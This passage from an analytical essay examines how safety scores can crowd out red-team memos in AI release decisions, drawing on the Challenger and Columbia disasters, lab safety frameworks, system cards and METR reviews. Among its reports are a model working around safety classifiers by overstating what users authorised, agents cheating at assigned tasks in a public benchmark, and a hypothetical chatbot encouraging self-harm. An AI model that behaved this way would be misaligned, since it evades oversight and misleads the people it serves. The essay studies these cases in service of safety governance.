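A long tradition in psychology gives reason to expect the opposite of quantification fixation, because a story about one person is more vivid than numbers. People often give more to one identified person in need than to a large group described by statistics, a pattern called the identifiable-victim effect. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught donors about this inconsistency, and the donors then gave less to the identified person but no more to the group. The effect may be fragile, since Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated one of those experiments with about 1,000 people and did not find it.

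*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared the persuasiveness of anecdotes and statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or they themselves were affected. Statistics were more persuasive when emotional engagement was low.

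The conditions conflict in a release decision. Encouraging self-harm is a severe threat and a health issue, so reviewers should tend to give the transcript more weight than the score. But the people at risk are users the reviewers will never meet, which should shift weight towards the score.

An earlier working paper, Freling (2014), helps a little to explain this conflict. Across four studies, being highly involved in a decision reduced the pull of anecdotes in people who didn't feel vulnerable and increased it in those who did. Release reviewers are highly involved. They aren't usually vulnerable to the harm itself, but they may feel vulnerable to blame, especially if a similar failure has recently been in the news. It's a guess, though, that fear of blame has the same effect as fear of illness.

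Qualitative findings may also carry more weight in moral decisions. *Does Counting Change What Counts?* suggests that people may rely too heavily on qualitative information when putting a number on something feels distasteful, as it can in these decisions. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* offers some support. Participants relied mainly on qualitative attributes that were easy to assess when they chose between treatments on ethical grounds, rated them, or judged them one after another. Numbers had more influence when participants saw the treatments side by side or had to supply a figure that would make two treatments equally acceptable.

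The two bodies of research used different kinds of words, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. The experiments by Chang and colleagues used labels such as "highly likely" or "moderate", which contain no people or events, while the persuasion studies used stories. Numbers seem to outweigh labels fairly reliably, but whether they outweigh stories depends on how much the audience feels is at stake.

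### From online choices to release reviews

Most participants in the quantification fixation experiments were members of the public who earned about 32 cents for a two-minute survey. People who decide on a model's release have days or weeks, know the tests, and argue with colleagues who may have noticed what they missed. None of the 21 experiments tested safety reviewers or group decisions. No independent team appears to have published a replication since the paper came out in October 2024. The original evidence is strong for its kind, with large samples, preregistered plans and similar results in many settings, but it all comes from one group of researchers.

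A bigger obstacle to applying the results is that a refusal rate and a red-team memo differ in content as well as format. In the experiments, Chang and colleagues kept the information constant so that only the format could explain a change in choices. Their results make it reasonable to suspect that format has some influence on such reviewers, but they don't measure how much it contributed to any particular decision.

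Choosing a hotel also differs in structure from deciding whether to release a model. A traveller cares about both price and comfort, and there is no correct way to trade one off against the other, whereas a score and a memo are usually both evidence of how safe the model is. The hiring experiment comes closest to a release decision in this respect, since both games were only clues to how well the worker did at trivia. It produced a difference of 12 points, one of the smaller effects, and participants had money at stake. This result may be a better guide to release reviews than the 39-point difference for used cars.

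Higher stakes alone are unlikely to remove the problem. The effect persisted when participants' own pay depended on the choice, although the sums were tiny, and rewards for accuracy didn't eliminate the preference for shared attributes in Slovic and MacPhillamy's experiments. Specific knowledge looks more promising, based on what Banker and colleagues found when evaluators learned how each measure related to strategy. An experienced reviewer who knows which failures a benchmark can't detect may well discount it properly, but a senior executive who sees the same benchmark on a slide an hour before the decision is in a position more like that of the survey participants.

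How the red team writes up its findings could therefore matter as much as who reads them. A label on a slide, such as "some concerns about long conversations", will probably carry less weight than a refusal rate that has risen from 97.1% to 98.4%. A transcript in which version B helps a distressed person plan to hurt themselves is a story about a severe threat to someone's health, and it could outweigh the scores even if the testers needed forty attempts to produce it and version A would have done the same.

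## Why organisations come to rely on numbers

A company can give its safety scores too much weight even if none of its staff prefer numbers to words. The executives who decide on a release usually read summaries rather than everything the testers wrote, and repeated summarising loses more of a description than of a score.

### How the memo on version B shrinks

In the invented case, the memo on version B might go from the tester to a team lead, then to the person who prepares the summary slide, then to the release committee, and finally to the author of the published card.

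| Stage | What remains of the memo | What remains of the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's memo | Two pages, with extracts from three conversations, the point at which B gave way, and a warning that A might do the same | 98.4%, up from 97.1% |
| Team lead's summary | "3 of 12 testers saw B encourage harmful plans in long conversations" | 98.4%, up from 97.1% |
| Slide | "Some concerns about long conversations" | 98.4%, up from 97.1% |
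| Committee's minutes | "Red-team concerns noted" | 98.4%, up from 97.1% |
| Published card | "Red teaming informed our safeguards" | 98.4%, up from 97.1% |

Nobody in this chain has to be careless or dishonest for this information to be lost. The team lead has nine other memos to combine and cuts the extracts to save space. The slide has a row for each test and a column for each version, so it has no obvious place for a finding that exists only for B. The committee's secretary records decisions rather than discussions, and the card leaves out how the testers produced the behaviour because readers might copy the method.

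Small losses at each handoff add up. If each of the four people who handle the memo after the tester has an 80% chance of keeping a given detail, that detail has only a 41% chance of reaching the card. The refusal rate is more likely to reach it because it is already short and has a place on the slide. Anyone with the test results can also spot an error in copying the rate, whereas changing "encouraged a user to hurt themselves" to "some concerns" looks like ordinary editing.

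However, only the figure itself is passed on. Someone's notes may say that the refusal test contains no long conversations, but people can leave that out as easily as they leave out the memo.

NASA lost information in much this way in January 2003, after a piece of debris struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers briefed a manager, Don McCormack, at 7 a.m. on 24 January, using charts of five possible damage scenarios. They stressed that they did not know where the debris had hit, and that they were using their damage-prediction tool on an object 400 times larger than the standard one in its database.

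An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing aloud, without the charts, for the team running the mission. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the chair, Linda Ham, restated his conclusion as no burn-through and therefore no catastrophic damage. The official minutes left out the debris strike. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth eight days later, killing all seven people on board.

The full briefing might not have changed the outcome, because the engineers themselves had concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. The part that disappeared was mostly their doubt about a calculation, so numerical evidence can also lose the qualifications it needs.

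### Simplifying in order to act

Senior managers can't read everything, so some simplification is necessary. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that a distant authority can tax, count or manage only what it can see in a standard form, so it simplifies what it governs. He calls the result legibility. One of his examples is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials were interested in timber yield. Foresters came to plant single species in straight rows, which made the forest easy to count and manage. The first plantings grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy.

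An executive who approves many releases a year is in a similar position to those officials. A table of refusal rates makes models legible, and without something like it the executive would have to trust whichever team spoke most convincingly. The table becomes dangerous when the company starts changing its models to suit it, as the foresters changed the forest.

Whoever makes a table must also decide what counts as the same. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, call comparing different things by a common metric "commensuration", and they treat it partly as a form of power. A scale that ranks very different jailbreaks by severity is one example. A refusal rate is another, because it usually counts every failure equally, whether the model helped with a rude letter or a weapon.

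Suppose one of model A's 29 failures in 1,000 requests was severe, and four of model B's 16 were. B looks safer if all failures count equally. If one severe failure counts as much as *w* minor ones, A's total is 28 + *w* and B's is 12 + 4*w*, so A is safer whenever *w* is above about 5.3. Whoever chose to count failures equally set *w* to 1, perhaps without noticing, and the committee sees only the resulting scores of 97.1% for A and 98.4% for B.

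A more sophisticated formula can leave things out too. In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned against "the dwarfing of soft variables" in trials, where factors that are easy to quantify crowd out those that aren't. He was replying to a lawyer and a statistician who had proposed that jurors use Bayes' rule. In their example, someone has killed a woman with a knife, and the knife carries a palm print like her boyfriend's, of a type found in one person in a thousand. By their calculation, a juror who had thought there was a 25% chance that the boyfriend used the knife to kill her should raise that estimate to 99.7%.

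Tribe pointed out that his opponents had assumed an innocent man's print could be on the knife only by coincidence, when someone might have framed him. If an innocent man had a 5% chance of his print being found because of framing (an invented figure), the result would fall from 99.7% to about 87%. Tribe suspected that his opponents overlooked framing because it was awkward to fit into their formula. He was guessing at their reasoning, and the formula can include framing once someone thinks of it. But jurors who saw only the 99.7% would have had little reason to look for what it left out.

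### Numbers as a defence against suspicion

Outside pressure can also push an organisation towards numbers. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) argues that such pressure is the main reason officials and professionals adopt strict quantitative methods. Numbers make a decision look impersonal, which matters most where elites are weak, people distrust private negotiation and trust in general is scarce, since experts whom everyone trusts can simply give their opinion.

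The professionals in Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* often resisted relying on numbers. Surfing Complexity's *book review trust in numbers* (2024) recounts how American accountants set their own standards to prevent others from imposing them. One accountant, Walter Wilcox, objected in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". Another review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust* in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how battles within the American federal bureaucracy encouraged ever more elaborate methods of cost-benefit analysis.

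If Porter is right, a developer that the public distrusts has a reason to favour scores regardless of how informative they are. A reviewer who releases version B because it beat version A on two standard tests can defend that decision to a regulator or a journalist more easily than one who delays it because three testers were worried, since the second reviewer also has to defend the testers' judgement. Fear of being blamed for ignoring a written warning could still lead a reviewer to act on the testers' concerns.

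### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from people on both sides of that argument.

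The engineers' main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature of any flight until then. Hot gas had got past the primary O-ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it, over an arc of 80 degrees in one and 110 degrees in the other. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the hardware, described the grease as "jet black" and believed that cold made the rings harder and slower to seal. The forecast for the new launch was about 26°F, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or above.

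During the teleconference someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns. He said that he couldn't, but that he knew the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more soot, and he later showed his managers photographs to make the point.

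NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had numbers to support his position. The shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch criteria, which set no temperature limit for the joints. In two tests at 30°F, O-rings had sealed in time, although the tests used a special device rather than a real joint.

Another Thiokol manager, Allan McDonald, argued that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald told the Commission that the propellant insulated itself so well that hours of extreme cold would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. The motor therefore met a numerical requirement that barely tested for the danger the engineers were worried about.

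The burden of proof had also moved. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, testified that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail.

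The threshold rule for delaying a release shows how demanding NASA's standard of proof was. Under that rule, NASA would be justified in requiring a 95% chance of disaster before a delay only if a needless delay were 19 times as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Nobody at NASA held that view, but demanding proof before a delay has the same effect as holding it.

Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked for about half an hour, and reversed the recommendation over the objections of Boisjoly and a colleague. The Commission concluded that they did so at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Commercial pressure therefore contributed to the reversal, along with the engineers' lack of a convincing number.

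The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials never heard about the dispute. The next morning an inspection team measured about 25°F on the surface of one booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the other. The team didn't report the readings, because no launch criterion covered surface temperature.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how her research led her to reject the idea that reckless managers had overruled wise engineers. In a decade of NASA's records, she found that managers and engineers had together accepted the O-ring damage flight after flight. Their first decision to accept it set a numerical standard, and each successful flight turned that standard into a precedent. She also found that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly's testimony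 that nobody spoke in favour of launching may therefore be too simple.

Vaughan concluded that the decision to launch Challenger was a mistake rather than misconduct, and she explains it partly by what she calls structural secrecy. Arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review reached the top as two pages and a ten-minute presentation, without the ambiguities. Strong words also lost their force. Boisjoly had warned of a "catastrophe" in 1985, but NASA used that word as an official category, which also covered the failure of more than 700 other parts.

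The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident documented a case in which a warning was lost between reviews. On 8 February 1985, Thiokol told NASA's booster office that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past the O-rings. At the top-level review on 21 February, the presentation did not mention temperature and described the damage as "acceptable".

### Whether better numbers would have stopped the launch

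Challenger can also be an argument for more quantitative analysis, because the engineers had a good deal of data and did not make the best use of it. In laboratory tests in 1985, Thiokol measured how well an O-ring kept contact with a metal surface as the gap between them opened. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

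Another measurement should have weakened confidence in NASA's safety margin. Thiokol had calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and tests showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal. On a flight in April 1985, a ring lost 0.171 inches in a different type of joint, at the nozzle. That ring had never sealed, and the calculation assumed that it would.

On the teleconference before the Challenger launch, people argued about two flights with O-ring damage, one cold and one warm, which made temperature look unimportant. The most useful comparison was across all the earlier flights, and it required no new tests. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage to the O-rings in the type of joint that later failed, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's argument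 that the decision would probably have been different if the engineers had shown how the O-rings performed on every flight.

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}}=\frac{35}{10{,}626}\approx 0.3\%$$

This is strong evidence that cold mattered, although choosing the dividing line after seeing the data tends to exaggerate the pattern. The evidence also concerns damage rather than total failure, and the launch would be more than 20 degrees colder than any before it. The engineers would still have needed judgement to argue that damage at 53°F meant disaster at 30°F. But if anybody had spent an hour on the analysis beforehand, Boisjoly could have given a number when asked for one.

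Likewise, a committee that asks testers to quantify their concern about version B can give them the means to do so, for instance by paying the same twelve people to test version A. If it asks for a figure that nobody has had the time or budget to produce, and then treats the lack of one as reassurance, it repeats NASA's mistake.

### What numbers protect against

Numbers can limit what powerful people do as well as help them. After the severe erosion in April 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Vaughan found that these waivers followed NASA's rules, which required a further review each time. But the procedure relied on the judgement of people who had already accepted the problem. A fixed temperature limit would have been harder to get around. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that "we wouldn't have launched"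 if the launch criteria had included a minimum of 53°F.

A published test also limits favouritism. If a company requires every new version to match the old one's refusal rate, a popular product team can't get an exception just by describing its model as safe. Outsiders with access to the model and the test can repeat the measurement, which isn't possible with a private conversation between a tester and an executive. Porter's account also supports this defence of numbers, since some of the experts who wanted the public to trust their judgement were also protecting their independence from the public.

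Removing the scores therefore wouldn't necessarily make the committee take the memo on B more seriously. It might listen to the team that built B and still ignore the testers. Even when scores lead the committee to overlook a finding, the company can make better decisions with them than without them.

### When a score becomes a target

These benefits are greatest when nobody is trying to produce a particular number. In 1975, while discussing monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people usually state it as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target".

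A safety score can be misleading even when no one cheats. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate versions of its chatbot and releases the one with the highest refusal rate on a safety test. Their true refusal rates average 97%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the test adds random error with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner will score about 98.3%, but its true rate will be only about 97.7%. About half of its apparent lead over the average is luck, because a version is more likely to score highest when the error is in its favour. Training the model on requests like those in the test can widen the gap between its score and its true rate, since the score may rise even if the model doesn't improve on other requests.

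In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. This is now known as Campbell's law. School tests are the standard example, because teachers who need good results may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bridges and Woolcock warn public managers that they may mistake reaching easily measured targets for wider success.

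At an AI company, the equivalent would be for staff to work on the kinds of request in the refusal test while nobody works on long conversations. The score would be higher than ever, but the released model would be worse in an area the score doesn't measure.

Red-team reports are harder to optimise for, because the developer doesn't know in advance what the testers will try. But a product team whose bonus depends on a clean report can still choose less experienced testers, or give them two days instead of two weeks.

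## What safety frameworks and system cards ask for and report

The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly don't make release depend on a refusal rate, so product teams have less reason to aim for a particular one. All three companies leave the decision to people who are supposed to judge the evidence as a whole. Scores matter more earlier, when they help determine whether anyone gathers further evidence, and again when the company writes its system card.

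### From preset tests to a "strong argument"

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. In September 2023, it based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments to introduce a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

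In October 2024, after about a year of using fixed tests, Anthropic dropped "prespecified evaluations" and required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that predefined tests could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six, because teams on the shorter schedule had tested often instead of thoroughly.

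The old policy also required tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It had relied on "rough predictions" instead.

Version 3, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic (2026) used biology to illustrate what had gone wrong with preset levels. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

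In version 3.4 of its safety framework, in force since July 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For basic chemical and biological weapons, for example, the argument must show that neither using nor stealing the model would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report with its evaluations, any other evidence it considered, an overall judgement of risk and an explanation of why the benefits justify that risk. It still publishes a system card for each new model.

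Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report, and colleagues review it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. They receive the colleagues' criticisms along with the report, so objections can reach them without being summarized by someone else. Thiokol's engineers had no such route to the senior shuttle officials. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on other developers' models being risky too.

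The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and Anthropic states the strength of these claims in words. It considers models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and severe unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely". The company supports the latter claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Only the alignment assessment includes the scored audits that dominate many discussions of a new model's behaviour.

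### Scores as alarms

OpenAI and Google DeepMind give scores a more formal role. OpenAI's advisory group must weigh all the evidence, but if no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may never ask for an expert deep dive. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) works similarly. The company defines critical capability levels and runs "early warning" tests, each with an alert threshold that a model should reach well before it becomes dangerous. An alert leads to closer assessment and a plan for safeguards. If a model reaches a critical level, a governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release.

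| Developer | What fixed scores do | What the decision rests on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing automatic | A "strong argument", set out in Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Can prompt expert deep dives | "The totality of available evidence" | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Can prompt closer assessment | A safety case for each critical level reached | A corporate governance body |

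An alarm of this kind guards against ignoring a high capability score, but it does less to catch a low score that is wrong. No alert threshold applies to a tester's written doubts, so someone has to decide that they deserve attention, and that person will usually have seen the reassuring score first.

Developers have also acted on suspected risks without a decisive test result. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability and applied stricter safeguards, although it said "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again describes "treating" its models as High, this time in both biology and cybersecurity, but places them below High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic says it applied its stronger safeguards in similar cases of doubt. These decisions suggest that companies don't always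 wait for a decisive score before acting, though adding safeguards is less of a sacrifice for a developer than cancelling a release.

### What laws and the White House Accord require

Anthropic says voluntary frameworks like its own helped inform early AI laws. Several of these laws now require developers to publish a framework, but none sets a passing score.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define levels of risk in measurable terms, which favours numerical evidence. They must also do open-ended testing, looking for unexpected behaviour rather than only asking a fixed list of questions. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched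 and found nobody qualified. Of the rules discussed here, the Code comes closest to requiring a search for problems that standard tests don't cover.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet these requirements with a table of scores, a long written argument, or both.

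The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026, adds outside audits. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards may determine whether auditors check only that a company ran the tests it promised or also ask what happened to its testers' objections.

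Most of these rules would probably not apply to the memo on version B. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic limits its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risks and handles other harms elsewhere, and the three areas of OpenAI's framework don't include users in distress. A company could follow every procedure described so far and release a chatbot that encourages self-harm in long conversations without having to explain why it did so.

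### What system cards compare and what they describe

The system cards cover a wider range of harms than the frameworks, and some contain more written explanation than others. The table below shows one part of the safety evidence for each of three releases.

| Release and subject | Compared with other models | Described in words |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, alignment summary | Overall misaligned behaviour and five specific behaviours | Incidents during internal use |
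| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Two tests of exploiting flaws, and refusals on jailbreak tests | An attack on a hardened browser |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, content safety | All the listed results, as percentage changes | Nothing from human testers |

By this rough count, comparisons outnumber descriptions in every row, but they don't always decide the outcome. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 begins with the automated audit, on which the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It then reports that staff monitoring the model's use inside the company caught rare cases of it working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. In this card, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures about incidents, even though the model had done better than Mythos 5 on the audit.

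OpenAI cited both kinds of evidence for Astra, and each made the other more convincing. The exploit tests allowed a comparison with Astra's predecessor, while the browser attack was closer to what the Critical threshold describes. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash gives outsiders the least information. It reports a percentage change with no absolute score or example, so they can't tell how often or how badly the model fails.

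An alarming finding can take up more room than the scores. The alignment chapter of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, opens with a highlighted passage of about four pages on "rare, highly-capable reckless actions". The automated audit begins 13 pages after that passage ends. Less dramatic evidence gets less space: casual reports from staff who had tried the model take up about a page. The card for Opus 5, from three months later, fits the crowding-out argument better. Anthropic introduces its alignment findings by calling Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", and lists three earlier models whose scores it beat.

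Descriptions can also make a rising number look less worrying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise from Anthropic's November card in which teams worked on difficult biology problems with Mythos 5.2's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers and overrating minor variations on existing work.

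Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed but wanted to know how high the figures would have to be for Anthropic to decide otherwise. In this case the number supported caution while the description supported release, so a company that always gave more weight to descriptions would not always be more careful.

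### Audits that turn transcripts into scores

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit has features of both safety scores and red-team findings. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of how the company tested Mythos Preview, describes about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, from which Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions on each model. An investigator model plays the user, makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls, and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, including safety, honesty and character.

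This is a large-scale version of turning a memo into a test. Staff can still read the transcripts, which most benchmarks don't allow.

Reviewers who see only the average will miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something severe in one session out of every 1,000, and the judge scores each session from 1 for harmless to 10 for severe. In an audit of 2,300 sessions, the failure will appear about twice and raise the average by less than 0.01 points. If it happens once in 10,000 sessions, the audit has roughly an 80% chance of missing it. Anthropic described the incidents its monitoring caught in Mythos 5.1 as "rare" or "very rare". Somebody has to read such cases one at a time, because average scores barely reflect them.

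### Public rankings

Outsiders now publish safety scores too. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 with results on how often AI agents cheat at the tasks people give them. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Differences this large are useful, especially to a customer choosing between two models from the same company. An outsider's ranking is also harder for a developer to select or leave out than its own test, though developers like to quote good results. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. A company in fourth place has an obvious reason to work on those 25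 scenarios before its next release, but following up a tester's worry about something else won't improve its rank.

### When the tests run out, ask the staff

By early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could carry out AI research by itself were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its February Risk Report, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, given three months and modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

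Five of the 16 participants first chose something higher. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) considered this a significant flaw in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

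Even a unanimous survey would have left a wide range of possibilities. All 16 employees would have ticked the lowest box whether they thought the chance that the model could replace a researcher was 1% or 40%. Under the rule for delaying a release, a company should wait once the probability passes 17% if the harm is five times as bad as a needless delay. The company can't tell from this survey whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

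The survey's wording also leaned towards reassurance. Staff filled in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

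People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so the average of 152% is a poor guide to individual estimates. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains.

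METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mostly for reasons outside the report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. The reasoning of the five employees who initially disagreed with the rest was more valuable than the survey's total, but Anthropic's published summary covers it in one sentence.

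### A threshold of two

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for automated research. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and better methods each normally triple what developers get out of their models in a year, the normal yearly gain is ninefold and the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

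Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it ruled out cases in which AI tools merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Then a model came close to it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. As with the briefing on Columbia's wing, the wider audience received the conclusion without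 the doubt.

METR also ran its own 11-week investigation, which drew on internal benchmark results, computing and staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives another example of how much the choice of measure matters. One of Anthropic's unreleased models scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, but was only about a month's progress ahead on a general index of capability.

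With a range that wide, the threshold alone can't settle the question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and decided a few days later that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered it. Mowshowitz disagreed with that decision and described such decisions in general as "a function of vibes": staff gather a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then the company decides whether they have gone up enough.

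### Too much discretion?

That complaint is the opposite of the worry about crowding out. If a company can always argue its way past a result, the weight its staff give to testers' memos doesn't matter. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and says that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

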